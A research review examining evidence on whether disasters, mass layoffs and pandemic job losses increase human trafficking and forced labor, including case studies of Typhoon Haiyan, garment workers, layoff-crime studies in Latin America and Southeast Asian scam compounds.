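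Nearly all the officials in Tacloban, the worst-hit city, believed that trafficking after the typhoon was a major concern. But only four investigations came up in the interviews, and none led to a prosecution. One was a misunderstanding. A 16-year-old girl had asked a man to pose as a relative so that she could board an evacuation flight. In another, women dressed as nuns had promised five girls school places in Manila. The police arrested the women six months after the typhoon.

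In Cebu and Manila, where many evacuees went, Weeks learned of seven more cases involving 25 people. One was a 49-year-old woman whose home the typhoon had flattened. She found domestic work and then accepted what was supposed to be a one-month job in another city. Her husband objected, but they needed the money. Her new employer held her and two other women for seven months without pay, beat them and threatened to kill them if they tried to escape.

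Weeks argues that the path from disaster to trafficking is usually indirect. Disasters destroy livelihoods, people then look for work in unfamiliar places, and some of them meet an employer or recruiter who exploits them. The woman's story fits this pattern well.

Weeks also concludes that people who left the disaster area faced a higher risk than those who stayed. This is plausible, but little evidence supports it. Nobody knows how many of the evacuees looked for work, and the interviews in Cebu and Manila covered only some of the organizations that might have met victims. Several of the cases may have been child labor rather than trafficking.

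The number in Tacloban was low, possibly because officials were unusually watchful and airport staff stopped children from leaving without relatives. Aid may also have made people less desperate. Relief organizations and the government distributed five million food packs in less than two months, and cash-for-work programs paid $34 million to 1.3 million people, or about $26 each.

But four investigations is a minimum, because Tacloban's prosecutor told Weeks that many reports to the welfare department never became cases, perhaps because victims disappeared or did not want to pursue them. Years later, staff at the city's shelter for women and girls told the news site Context that admissions were growing, although the foreign aid money had long since run out. The growth could be a delayed effect of the typhoon, but it could equally reflect new kinds of exploitation. One resident's boyfriend,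 for example, had sold her through online bookings.

The Haiyan evidence counts heavily against the idea that traffickers carried off large numbers of children in the first few weeks. It is much less informative about whether lost livelihoods increased trafficking over the following years.

### Disasters across 120 countries

*Human Trafficking and Natural Disasters* (Boria, 2016), an undergraduate thesis at Boston College, compares 120 countries by whether the US State Department's trafficking report mentions trafficking from one to another. The report did so for 4.6% of country pairs. A disaster in the country of origin in 2012 raised the probability of a mention by 1.4 percentage points, or about 30% of the 4.6% average.

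When Boria controlled for GDP, unemployment and trade, only 0.2 of the 1.4 points disappeared. Boria infers that disasters increase trafficking mostly in other ways, for instance by creating instability. But national statistics are a poor guide to what families have lost, since a flood can ruin thousands of farmers without visibly changing GDP. The thesis even found that disasters were associated with lower unemployment, perhaps because rebuilding creates jobs or because people stop looking for work.

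The timing is a more serious problem. If disasters lead to trafficking by destroying livelihoods, the effect should take months to appear. Yet once Boria controlled for world region, having a disaster in 2011 no longer predicted trafficking in 2012, while having one in 2012 still did. The number of people affected in 2011 still mattered, but less than the number affected in 2012. Each million people affected raised the probability of trafficking by 0.1 percentage points for 2011 disasters and 0.5 points for 2012 disasters. Because the stronger results link disasters and trafficking within the same year, a typhoon in December 2012 could be counted as the cause of a trafficking route that had existed since January.

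The outcome measure also records only whether American officials described a route, not how many people traffickers moved along it. About 72% of the countries had a disaster in 2012, so the comparison depends on the unusual minority that did not. The thesis adds little evidence that disasters cause trafficking.

Boria looked only at disasters in the places victims come from. A disaster could also draw trafficked workers in, because contractors need many laborers quickly and inspectors may be busy elsewhere. An earthquake zone can then have both desperate residents and employers short of workers, which the evidence on labor shortages suggests is the most dangerous combination.

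### Drought in Ethiopia, typhoons in the Philippines

Nimkar and Schweers compared Ethiopia and the Philippines, which experience different kinds of shock. They surveyed 195 households in two communities in Ethiopia and 560 households in four in the Philippines, and held 72 interviews and group discussions. The IOM had selected the communities because they were vulnerable to extreme weather.

| Survey answers | Ethiopia | Philippines |
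|---|---|---|
| Weather with the greatest effect on households | Drought (45%) | Heat (23%), typhoons (21%) |
| Income fell in the past five years | 35% | 22% |
| Migrants often face exploitation where they go | 39% | 14% |
| Has a passport | None | 3% |

Differences in how people migrate could explain the gap between Ethiopia and the Philippines even if the weather had been the same, so we can't conclude that droughts lead to more exploitation than typhoons. Filipinos mostly go abroad through registered recruitment agents, and almost all the migrants whom Nimkar and Schweers interviewed had attended an official briefing before they left. In Ethiopia, relatives often put migrants in touch with smugglers. The survey also covered people's beliefs about migrants in general, not their own experience of trafficking.

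The comparison is more useful for showing that many people in both countries knew migrants risked exploitation and were willing to go anyway. This suggests that warnings alone may not stop someone who urgently needs money. The girls in the Philippine shelters, by contrast, had underestimated the dangers.

Losing income may also push people toward riskier destinations. In Ethiopia, more respondents said their household strongly wished to move within the country (49%) than abroad (33%). A returned migrant in the Philippines said she had gone abroad only because wages were higher there and her family needed as much money as possible after a disaster. Women in the Philippines may face more of this pressure, since men often stay behind to look after the land and what is left of the house.

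### The missing global evidence

By January 2023, the UN was linking climate change to increased trafficking (Black, 2023). But a 2021 literature review that Weeks cites found only a handful of peer-reviewed articles on disasters and trafficking, none of which contained empirical research.

Newer work has mostly described how disasters might lead to trafficking. IOM's *Climate Chains* (2025) also covers Ethiopia and the Philippines. PreventionWeb's *Climate chains* summarizes its model as one in which climate events disrupt livelihoods and make people more vulnerable and more eager to migrate, which can lead to exploitation. The IOM sees evidence of a direct link between climate events and trafficking but says the exact mechanisms are not yet fully understood.

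Anti-Trafficking Review's *Publication of issue 25* (2025) introduces a special issue that adds case studies from Asia, Africa and the Americas, including research on families who marry off daughters early after a disaster. Scissa (2026) discusses Italian judgments that granted refugee status in cases of trafficking linked to disaster displacement. Each judgment can establish only what happened to one person, so it cannot show how many others would have been trafficked without the disaster. In January 2026, GI-TOC (2026), a research group on organized crime, was still calling for climate change and organized crime to be studied together.

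Nobody has yet measured the prevalence of forced labor before and after a series of disasters, both in places they hit and in places they missed. The Bangladeshi and Philippine data make it likely that disasters have an effect, but its size will remain unknown until someone takes those measurements.

### How climate shocks compare with job loss

A layoff is more like a drought than a typhoon, because layoffs and droughts reduce people's incomes but leave their homes and the local police more or less intact. Both can also hit a whole community at once, so relatives and neighbors who might have lent money may need it themselves. People probably do not take the most dangerous offers until their savings run out, so a study that covered only the first few weeks after a mass layoff could miss most of the trafficking.

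Unlike a layoff, a storm can leave a family with a roof to replace as well as lost income, and people who have lost their identity documents may only be able to find informal work. Rebuilding also increases the demand for labor nearby, whereas a factory closure usually reduces it. Laid-off workers may therefore have to travel farther to find work, and depend more on whoever arranges the journey.

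A well-publicized disaster attracts help. After Typhoon Haiyan, people in Tacloban received food and paid work, and officials watched for traffickers. The closure of a mine or call center rarely brings such help, although workers with formal contracts may receive severance pay or unemployment insurance, which few small farmers have.

A farmer can also usually plant again when the rain returns, and may be able to borrow against the next harvest. A lender has much less reason to expect repayment from a laid-off worker whose occupation has disappeared for good.

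## Factory closures and mass layoffs

Mass layoffs are the closest historical parallel to the job losses AI might cause, but there is little direct evidence on whether layoffs lead to forced labor. The main survey of laid-off workers has no figures from before the layoffs, and the strongest causal studies measure whether people who lose their jobs turn to crime.

Reviews of the research on trafficking do not fill this gap. Washburn, Diener and colleagues (2022), in *Modern slavery and labor exploitation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, searched several databases for "human trafficking" together with terms such as "root causes" and "causal pathways". They used the results to model how poverty, unemployment and family crises can lead to exploitation, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, but did not estimate how much a layoff adds to the risk. None of their listed search terms refers to layoffs or plant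 closures, so they could have missed studies of these.

### Garment workers in the pandemic

When shops in rich countries closed in March 2020, clothing brands canceled orders, and some refused to pay for clothes that factories had already made. Factories cut hours and dismissed workers, and some factories went bankrupt.

*The Unequal Impacts of Covid-19 on Global Garment Supply Chains* (LeBaron, Kyritsis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,140 garment workers in Ethiopia, Honduras, India and Myanmar, conducted between November 2020 and February 2021. The debt figures in Polanco Leal and colleagues' review come from this survey. Staff of the Worker Rights Consortium, a group that monitors factories, started with workers they already knew and asked them to suggest others. The workers came from 302 factories, but the sample does not represent garment workers in general.

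At the time of the survey, 822 of the workers were still at their pre-pandemic factory, 197 had found another job and 121 had no work. Of the 145 whose employers had terminated their contracts, 93 received no severance pay and only 30 received everything they were owed. Of the 197 who found new jobs, 134 had no written or oral contract, 73 said their conditions were worse than before and 48 said they were better. Across the whole sample, the number of people with no savings rose from 704 to 882.

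LeBaron and colleagues measured the risk of forced labor by asking about 13 problems, including threats, physical abuse, false promises, late wages and restricted access to toilets or water. They averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 1. They did not classify each worker as forced or free, because they think many workers move between the two. But the score gives gender discrimination the same weight as physical abuse and does not require a threat of any penalty, so it cannot show how many workers were in forced labor as the ILO defines it.

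Among the 1,019 people with jobs, 35% reported verbal abuse, 24% threats or intimidation, 22% unfair wage deductions and 19% restricted access to toilets or water. (The summary of the study gives 34% for threats, but the number of workers shows that this is a slip.)

Workers who had stayed in the same factory scored higher than those who had changed jobs. The gap was 0.073 points, or about a third of a standard deviation, after controlling for country, working hours, debt and other differences. This is surprising if losing a job exposes people to coercion.

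However, the comparison leaves out the 121 people without work, for whom LeBaron and colleagues did not calculate a score. Some of them may have taken a bad job and lost it. Those who had changed jobs had probably spent less time with their new employer, so problems had less time to arise. Some had also resigned from their old jobs, perhaps to escape mistreatment.

Layoffs elsewhere may also have made things worse for people who kept their jobs. In follow-up interviews, most workers said they could not leave because they had no other way to make a living. But demand for clothes had also fallen, so Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model does not clearly predict whether coercion should have risen in these factories.

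Several workers in Ethiopia said that if they quit, their managers would refuse to give them a document certifying their experience, and they would have to start again elsewhere at lower pay. This is closer to forced labor than a shortage of jobs is, because the employer imposes the penalty. But the researchers chose interviewees partly for having reported signs of forced labor, so the interviews do not show how common this was.

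Workers who had taken on more debt during the pandemic also scored 0.039 points higher. Debt may have kept them from leaving bad jobs, or they may have borrowed because their employers docked their wages. One woman in Honduras took out a second loan because her first lender had threatened her and her children. Such threats are serious but do not by themselves amount to debt bondage.

### What the survey can show without a baseline

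LeBaron and colleagues had not surveyed these workers before the pandemic, so they asked them to compare their current conditions with those they remembered. Among workers still in the same factory, 99 of the 206 who reported unfair wage deductions said they had not experienced them before, compared with 63 of the 222 who reported threats. Employers' shortage of cash may explain why deductions were more often new.

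But asking people about new problems can suggest a rise where there was none. Suppose 200 of 1,000 workers faced threats before the pandemic and 200 face them now, but 60 of the current cases are new. If researchers ask only the current 200 what has changed, they will find the 60 new cases and miss the 60 workers who are no longer threatened. LeBaron and colleagues' comparison appears to have this weakness, because it covers only the 554 workers in the same factory who had experienced at least one problem.

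In addition to the pandemic, two hurricanes hit Honduras in November 2020, just before the survey began there, and war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region the same month. Workers who remembered the previous year as better may have been recalling a time before the hurricanes or the war, as well as before the layoffs.

A better test would compare factories that lost their orders with similar factories that did not. Industry representatives told LeBaron and colleagues that sales of sportswear and basic clothing had held up during lockdowns. If workers who made formal clothes reported a larger increase in threats than workers who made sportswear in the same city, the loss of orders would be a more convincing explanation.

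### Why recorded cases fell

Many garment workers reported new mistreatment, but aid organizations registered 36% fewer cases of forced labor exploitation during the pandemic, partly because victims were harder to find.

Washburn and colleagues cite a UNODC survey in which respondents from 46 countries described problems with law enforcement during the pandemic. Of the respondents, 44% said the public was reporting fewer suspected trafficking cases, and 24% said no labor inspections had taken place.

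*COVID-19 and Modern Slavery* (Journal of Modern Slavery, 2021) introduces studies of how the pandemic affected modern slavery in particular countries. In Australia, which relies on the police to identify trafficking victims, the government moved police resources to the emergency response. The federal police then referred far fewer people to the national support program. Many service providers had also closed, so victims had fewer places to report abuse. Companies postponed audits that might have found forced labor among their suppliers.

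Registered cases could have dropped by 36% even if the true number of victims rose by 10%, provided the detection rate fell by about 42%. A fall that large is plausible where inspections stopped, but nobody measured the detection rate, so the drop in cases is not evidence that the layoffs were harmless.

A study of migrants in Israel, in the same journal issue, found that job loss and increased employer control affected different groups. Large numbers of asylum seekers lost their jobs and had no government support, which left many destitute and easier to exploit. Migrant care workers mostly kept their jobs, but lockdown rules kept them in their employers' homes even on their days off, and the government allowed employers to check whom they had met.

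### Layoffs and crime in Brazil

The evidence on whether job loss leads to crime is much stronger, because researchers can link court and police records to people's employment histories.

Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022), in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, used such records for men in formal jobs from 2009 to 2017. They studied firms with at least 15 workers that dismissed a third or more of their workforce within a year. Any one worker's behavior is unlikely to cause a layoff that large. They matched each dismissed man with a man of the same age, in the same industry and state and with similar pay, who kept his job that year, and used difference-in-differences to compare how often the two groups were prosecuted.

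Before the layoffs, the difference between the groups was stable. Afterward, the dismissed men's annual probability of prosecution rose 23%, by 0.12 percentage points from a base of 0.52%. That is about one more man prosecuted each year for every 1,000 laid off. The effect lasted through all four years of follow-up.

Prosecutions of people caught in the act, which leave the authorities less discretion, rose even more sharply, by 134%. This suggests that the police were not simply paying more attention to unemployed men. The relationship between lost earnings and crime was unchanged when Britto and colleagues looked only at plant closures, in which employers have little choice about whom to dismiss.

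Prosecutions for crimes that bring in money rose by 43%, and those for drug trafficking by more than half, as we would expect if losing a job makes illicit work more attractive. But prosecutions for traffic offenses and disobeying the authorities also rose, and these offenses bring in no money. Britto and colleagues conclude that stress explains part of the effect, so not all of the extra crime was committed to replace lost wages.

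The effect was largest among men who were young or had been in their jobs only briefly. Education and previous earnings made little difference. Recently hired workers tend to have less saved and receive less on dismissal. Brazilian employers must provide the equivalent of about 1.36 months' wages for each year of service, so a man dismissed after six months gets about three weeks' wages. A shortage of cash is therefore a likely cause, and unemployment insurance offset the increase in crime while the payments lasted.

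Layoffs affected families as well. Sons who lived with a dismissed parent were 18% more likely to face prosecution, although their own employment had not changed. A study of layoffs and forced labor that followed only the dismissed workers could miss harm to their families.

### Recruitment and credit in Medellín

Khanna, Medina and colleagues (2021), in *Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia*, found a similar effect in Medellín, a city with powerful street gangs. They followed 457,096 workers and compared those at firms that had mass layoffs in 2010 with those at other firms. In the year before the layoffs, 0.16% of workers at the affected firms were arrested for the first time. The probability of a first arrest rose by 47% in the year of the layoffs and was still 35% higher the year after. The 47% increase amounts to less than one extra arrest per 1,000 workers.

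The effect was greater in shrinking industries, where arrests rose by 70% in the first year, than in growing ones. That fits the idea that people turn to crime when they cannot find another job in their industry. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and young men may be more common in shrinking industries.

Khanna and colleagues also cite interviews in which young men in Medellín said gangs looked for people who were idle and had no good job. One said that gang members used to hang around his neighborhood, act friendly and offer him money. Gang members often earn more than people with the same education can in legal jobs. These interviews show how a recruiter can take advantage of unemployment, but not how many of the laid-off workers gangs approached.

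Khanna and colleagues then tested whether access to credit changed the effect of layoffs on crime. A 2009 reform allowed some shops and finance companies to become banks, and 19 new branches had opened in the city by the end of 2011. Workers who lived near a new branch could borrow more easily, for reasons that probably had little to do with their own finances. In 2011 and 2012, layoffs led to fewer arrests among workers the researchers expected to have more credit because of where they lived than among other workers. They conclude that access to credit might entirely cancel the effect of job loss on crime.

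That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Living one kilometer closer to a new branch raised a worker's predicted credit by only about 25,000 pesos, or $13, compared with average monthly earnings of about $460. A few people may have received much larger loans and most none, but it is risky to predict the effects of a large expansion of credit from such small average differences. The result is still consistent with the evidence from Tanzania that families with access to finance cope better with a loss of income.

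### Factory jobs and drug gangs in Mexico

Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima (2018), in *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico*, studied whole towns and cities instead of individual workers. When Chinese exports to the United States grew, Mexican factories that made the same goods lost business. Dell and colleagues used a shift-share design to predict where this competition would hit hardest, and used the prediction as an instrument for manufacturing job losses in 520 urban municipalities between 2007 and 2010.

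The table shows how much the annual rate of drug-related homicides rose when manufacturing employment fell by one standard deviation, or about 5% of the non-agricultural workforce.

| Municipalities | Extra drug-related homicides per 100,000 people | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All 520 | 5.4 | 0.9 fewer to 11.8 more |
| 144 with no known drug trade | About zero | 2.5 fewer to 1.7 more |
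| 293 with a major trafficking group | 30.1 | 2.7 to 57.5 more |

The estimate for all municipalities is imprecise, but the result also holds over the longer period 1998–2013. In those years, a job loss of the same size relative to the usual variation raised the overall homicide rate by about 12 per 100,000, and this estimate is much more precise. Later job losses did not generally predict changes in violence in the 15 years before 2007, so violence does not seem to have already been rising faster in the places that lost jobs.

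Dell and colleagues attribute the pattern to how trafficking groups use labor. These groups employ more lookouts than any other type of worker, and lookouts have to know the area and watch for police and rivals. When local factories close, lookouts become cheaper to hire, smuggling routes through the town become more profitable, and rival groups fight over the routes. Cocaine seizures also rose after job losses, but only where the drug trade was already present.

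It therefore seems to matter who is recruiting when the factory closes. Mahmoud and Trebesch found something similar in eastern Europe, where migrants faced a higher risk of trafficking in regions that already had a lot of migration. A closure could be much more dangerous in a town with an established network of exploitative recruiters than in one without. But the Mexican comparison is less certain than it may appear from the table, because Chinese competition was a fairly weak predictor of job losses in the municipalities with major groups, and those places may have differed in other ways.

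Violence can also rise for reasons other than unemployment. *NAFTA and Drug-Related Violence in Mexico*, by Hornung, Hidalgo and Selaya, finds that drug-related homicides rose along likely trafficking routes after the North American Free Trade Agreement opened the border to more trade in 1994, and attributes the rise to profits from smuggling. A newer abstract of the research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The downside of NAFTA?* (2026), puts the rise at 2.1 per 100,000 people, or 26% of the earlier average, and reports that changes in workers' other opportunities cannot explain it. This does not contradict Dell and colleagues, who studied a different shock, but a rise in drug violence alone does not show that desperate workers have joined gangs.

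### From illicit work to forced labor

A layoff can lead to forced labor only if the people who lose their jobs become more willing to take a risky offer, a recruiter reaches them, and someone then coerces them. The Brazilian and Colombian studies provide strong evidence that job loss makes people more willing to take risks, at least illegal ones. The Mexican results and the interviews from Medellín suggest that criminal groups take advantage of this. None of the three studies tests whether coercion follows.

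Some of the extra arrests after layoffs could be of people who were forced to commit crimes, as happens in online scam compounds, but the studies have no information on threats. If one laid-off man works as a lookout for the money and can quit, and another does it because he knows the gang will kill him if he stops, only the second is in forced labor. If the police arrest them both, the records will list two offenders without showing that one was forced.

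The crime studies also reveal little about women. Britto and colleagues studied mainly men and excluded sexual offenses, because courts often keep those cases secret. In Medellín, layoffs reduced women's and men's earnings by similar amounts, but the rise in arrests was mostly among men. The women were not necessarily safer, because arrest records don't count victims, such as a woman who loses her job and accepts domestic work from an employer who then locks her in.

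Layoffs could also increase the number of exploiters. In Willert's model, enslavement rises with the number of would-be exploiters per worker, and a man who turns to crime after losing his job might recruit or guard victims. Neither the Brazilian nor the Colombian study reports trafficking as a separate category of crime, so this possibility is also untested.

Direct evidence is lacking partly because forced labor is rare in the general population. About 3.5 in every 1,000 people worldwide are in forced labor. If a layoff raised that rate by 23%, as much as layoffs raised prosecutions in Brazil, it would become 4.3 per 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 94,000 laid-off workers and 94,000 similar workers who had kept their jobs. That total is more than twice the number of people interviewed in the global surveys.

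A study would be much more practical among workers who face a high risk. Jackson and colleagues found a 17% rate of forced labor among migrants in Thailand. At that rate, researchers could detect a 23% increase with about 1,600 people in each group, if they could draw random samples. They would have to interview the workers before any layoffs and then spend several years following those who lost their jobs, including anyone who moved away to find work.

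## Educated job seekers in online scam compounds

Online scam compounds are guarded sites, most of them in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups hold workers and make them defraud strangers over the internet. Many of the victims had applied for what looked like an office job. The compounds are the main exception to the usual association of trafficking with poor people who have had little schooling. If large numbers of white-collar workers lose their jobs, some could end up in places like these, so it matters whether earlier job losses led people there.

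### From a job offer to forced fraud

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed and surveyed 19 survivors from ten countries in 2025 for its report *A Wicked Problem* (2026). Recruiters had offered them ordinary jobs, such as sales, programming, interpreting or restaurant work. Some recruiters held several rounds of interviews and tested applicants' English and typing, as a real employer might. Recruiters often arranged the flights and pressed people to leave within days.

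Once the workers arrived, managers typically took their passports, locked them in and made them work up to 19 hours a day. Workers who missed their targets risked beatings, hunger or sale to another compound. All the survivors had suffered or witnessed treatment that OHCHR considers torture.

Many job seekers were in debt before they arrived at the compounds. One family had mortgaged its farm and taken out a bank loan to pay a recruiter $3,000. *Cyber Slavery Infrastructures* (Sarkar and Shukla, 2025) describes four Indians whose recruiter promised them $818 a month for two months and $467 a month after that. Each paid a fee of about $1,750, more than the promised pay for the first two months. Inside the compounds, fines for missed targets and minor infractions added to what workers owed, and managers combined this debt bondage with violence.

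Forced criminality means forcing trafficked people to commit crimes. It is the third most commonly detected form of trafficking, according to ICAT's *Forced into Crime* (2026), a joint statement by UN and other international agencies.

### How many people are in the compounds?

OHCHR estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in the scam industry. More recently, UNODC said that authorities and others had identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in Southeast Asia's compounds (reported in Koroleva 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*).

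Nobody has counted the workers directly. OHCHR took its figure from other reports, including *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), by a study group at the United States Institute of Peace. The group estimated that there were 305,000 scammers in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos and half a million worldwide, according to USAGM's *Southeast Asia scam centers swindle billions*. Those totals include people who chose the work, so they are not estimates of how many people were victims.

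The estimates may also be less independent than they look. In 2023, OHCHR cited "credible sources" for its figures of at least 120,000 people forced to run scams in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia, as UNOG Newsroom reported. The trade news site Commsrisk lists 120,000 scammers in Cambodia, 100,000 in Myanmar and 85,000 in Laos, which add up to 305,000. The first two numbers match OHCHR's with the countries swapped. This could be a coincidence, or the later estimate could partly repeat the earlier one.

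UNODC qualified the early figures with "if accurate" in 2023, according to The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia’s ‘Scamdemic’* (2023). Arab News' *Scam centers in southeast Asia are on the rise despite crackdowns* (2025) still used the 2023 figures, but without that caution.

UN News' *Forced online scams* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of people are trafficked into scams every year, while the estimates above are of the number of people in the industry at one time. Keeping 300,000 places filled would take 600,000 people a year if the average worker stayed for six months, or 150,000 if the average stay were two years.

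Some educated workers have ended up in forced labor in scam compounds. But even if all 300,000 people in the compounds were in forced labor, they would make up about 1% of the estimated 27.6 million people in forced labor worldwide.

Very few victims appear in official records. Authorities removed 6,364 people from a special economic zone in Laos between September 2022 and December 2024, and formally recognized only 25 as trafficking victims. The IOM assisted about 3,500 victims of forced criminality across Southeast Asia from 2022 to 2025, most of them from Indonesia, India, Sri Lanka, Ethiopia, Kenya and Bangladesh.

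### Who the victims are

The IOM's director told reporters in July 2026 that recruiters look for people who speak English well and often have degrees (Associated Press, *Criminal gangs increasingly lure victims to work in online scam centers*, 2026). The IOM may meet an unrepresentative group of victims, since captives who speak English can more easily contact an embassy or an aid organization.

OHCHR's survey gives percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of people.

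| When recruited | Survivors, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Had a degree | 11 |
| Had some college education | 3 |
| Had only secondary education | 4 |
| Had only primary education | 1 |
| Were unemployed or working part-time | 9 |
| Were actively looking for something better | 14 |
| Did not know that scam compounds existed | 15 |

Most of the 19 survivors in OHCHR's sample were well educated, but the sample is tiny. Even if it had been random, the true share of survivors with a degree could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. OHCHR also thinks recruiters now target a wider range of people. One expert told its researchers about many survivors who did not know how to use a phone.

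Ten of the 19 were neither unemployed nor working part-time, so job loss was probably not the immediate reason most of them left. For 13 of the 19, the promised pay was the most important or a very important reason for accepting the offer. One Bangladeshi man was working as an engineer in a textile factory when a recruiter offered him a computer operator's job at more than five times his salary.

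The nine who were short of work do not show that unemployment raises the risk either, because there is no comparison group. Many people who take genuine jobs abroad are also unemployed beforehand. It would be useful to ask the same questions of people who answered similar advertisements and got genuine jobs.

Sarkar and Shukla have a much larger dataset, of 29,466 Indians who traveled to Cambodia, Myanmar, Thailand or Vietnam between January 2022 and May 2024 and had not returned by the time their visas expired. They describe these people as victims of "cyber slavery", but more than two-thirds had gone to Thailand, where people overstay for many reasons. About 72% were men, and the paper describes the typical target as a young job seeker in debt, with some English and basic computer skills. That description may be right, but the dataset cannot confirm it because it is based only on who had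 not returned.

### Willing workers

Some people know before they go that the work involves fraud. A man from Myanmar, unemployed and in hiding after joining the civil disobedience movement, accepted a job in the scam hub of Shwe Kokko despite knowing this, because he felt he had no other option. Survivors also told OHCHR about colleagues who had gone deliberately because they desperately needed the money.

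OHCHR says most workers were deceived about the job, the conditions or both. It acknowledges that some are low-level criminals attracted by easy profits, and that poor screening makes it hard to tell how many of them were also coerced. Most people who expected to commit fraud did not expect to be detained or beaten.

Even a worker who took the job willingly is in forced labor once the managers lock the gates and beat anyone who tries to leave.

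Sarkar and Shukla warn that some victims may become willing participants and carry on with fraud because it pays. A survivor from Bangladesh told OHCHR about a Ugandan colleague who was homeless and out of work after his release. The colleague considered going back to the compound because he could at least get food and earn something there.

Education does not help investigators tell victims from offenders. Sarkar and Shukla report that 45% of the people arrested for online fraud by a police bureau in the Indian state of Telangana had professional degrees.

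### Did pandemic job losses feed the compounds?

The scam compound industry grew quickly during the pandemic, when millions of people were out of work. GI-TOC's *Compound crime* (2025) describes criminals taking advantage of governments' focus on COVID-19 to expand their scam operations.

Several victims had lost jobs before they were recruited. A woman from the Philippines told researchers that she had applied for more than 100 jobs without success, and that a scam operation then replied immediately. A Sri Lankan man with a degree in human resources lost his job as a travel agent and was doing casual construction work when a recruiter found him. The IOM describes a university graduate, fluent in English and Chinese, who was looking for work after a wave of job losses in Dubai.

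These accounts make it very likely that job loss led some people to the compounds, but they cannot show that the compounds would have been smaller without it. Of OHCHR's 19 survivors, 17 entered in 2023 or later, after the worst of the layoffs had passed. This delay is not strong evidence against the pandemic explanation, since people may take dangerous offers only after their savings run out. Youth unemployment in East Asia, Southeast Asia and the Pacific was also still higher in 2023 than in 2019, according to ILO figures that OHCHR cites.

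Hotels and casinos also lost their customers during the pandemic, and criminals turned many of them into scam sites, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. Because the pandemic produced both job seekers and empty buildings, we cannot tell from the timing of the growth which mattered more.

Geography is more informative. People lost jobs all over the world, and victims have come from dozens of countries, but INTERPOL estimates that 74% of the compounds are in the Mekong region. Unemployment cannot explain that concentration. Several local conditions probably can:

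- **Conflict.** Myanmar became the center of the industry in the fighting that followed the 2021 coup, according to ASPI's *Scamland Myanmar* (2025), from an Australian research institute. The conflict also drove people from their homes, and recruiters now target them.
- **Weak regulation.** Governments created special economic zones with few rules in order to attract investors. New Lines Institute (2026) argues that this also made them ideal for criminal groups.
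- **Corruption.** UNODC believes that large scam centers "could not exist without some official complicity". Survivors described police officers visiting compounds and taking payments from managers.

Fraud is also extremely profitable. Compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos took in about $43.8 billion in 2023, equal to about 40% of the three countries' combined official GDP, according to *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025), by the US congressional commission USCC. Divided among 305,000 workers, that is about $144,000 each. Both numbers are rough, but one survivor's contract suggests they are the right order of magnitude. Managers made him sign up for 18 months and required him to bring in $200,000 in that time, or about $133,000 a year.

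By comparison, the four Indians in Sarkar and Shukla's example would have earned less than $10,000 a year even at the higher of the two wages they were promised. When a worker is worth this much to an employer, the labor demand effect gives the employer a strong reason to use force, and bribes keep the risk of punishment low.

Job losses probably affected who took the offers and how easily recruiters found them, while profits and protection determined where the compounds grew and how large they became. To measure the role of job loss, researchers could check whether more people from towns with more layoffs later ended up in the compounds. The closest evidence is from Vietnam, where a charity reports that the provinces with the most victims have high rates of poverty, informal work and out-migration. This resembles Mahmoud and Trebesch's finding about eastern European regions with many migrants,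 but it does not isolate the effect of layoffs.

### Raids, releases and new sites

In early 2025, Thailand cut electricity, internet access and fuel to compounds across its border with Myanmar. About 7,000 people left sites there in just over two weeks that February. In October, more than 1,000 people reportedly got out of the KK Park compound in a single day. The same month, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on 146 people linked to the Prince Holding Group in Cambodia, and American authorities seized bitcoin worth $14 billion. Cambodia later arrested and deported the businessman at the center of the case.

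Police in other regions have also made arrests. UNICRI's *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026) lists two INTERPOL operations announced in the first half of 2026. One, against online scams in Africa, led to 651 arrests, and the other, against cybercrime in the Middle East and North Africa, led to 201. These totals don't measure how many compounds closed, and some of the people arrested could have been working under duress.

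In July 2026, UNODC said that criminals in Southeast Asia were still outpacing crackdowns, according to DVB's *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific* (2026). Some groups have moved to more remote parts of the region and others have expanded abroad, as UNODC had warned in a report covered by Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*. OHCHR cites reports of scam centers in South Asia, the Pacific islands, the Gulf states, West Africa and the Americas. Some operations can reportedly move within 24 hours.

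A raid that frees workers without stopping the operators can increase the total number of people trafficked. Suppose police free all 1,000 workers in a compound, and the owners reopen nearby and recruit 1,000 more. The number of people held is still 1,000, but 2,000 have now been trafficked. OHCHR reports that operators quickly replace released workers.

Many survivors are also at least as desperate after their release as they were when they accepted the offer. They may owe money for the original journey and for a ransom, and some countries fine them for overstaying their visas or prosecute them for the fraud. About 70% of the survivors OHCHR surveyed wanted to migrate again. In June 2026, according to ICAT, UN member states agreed for the first time that people whose traffickers force them to commit crimes are victims and that states must treat them as such. If governments do so, more survivors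 may come forward.

### Spotting deceptive job advertisements

Job boards could block false offers before anyone travels if they had a way to recognize them. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *The Trafficker's Pitch*, collected 85,841 advertisements from lesser-known job boards, many of them in Chinese or Russian for work in the United States. They labeled an advertisement "risky" if its phone number also appeared on an escort website, which applied to about 3% of them, and trained software to recognize risky advertisements from their wording alone, with the phone numbers removed.

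To test the labels, people read a sample of the advertisements and looked for known warning signs, such as vague duties or very high pay. They found at least one sign in 239 of 250 risky advertisements and in 9 of 170 others. The wording of the two groups therefore differs, but the test does not show that anyone who answered a risky advertisement became a victim. A phone number shared with an escort site is also weak evidence about scam compounds, which advertise different jobs in different countries.

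Compound recruiters may be harder to catch this way. Experts told OHCHR that criminals have learned to offer believable salaries, because very high ones make people suspicious. Seven of the 19 survivors were recruited by someone they knew and trusted, and another seven first heard about the job from such a person. Removing an advertisement might still have helped where a friend had innocently passed it on, but it would not have helped the man whose roommate in Dubai recruited him.

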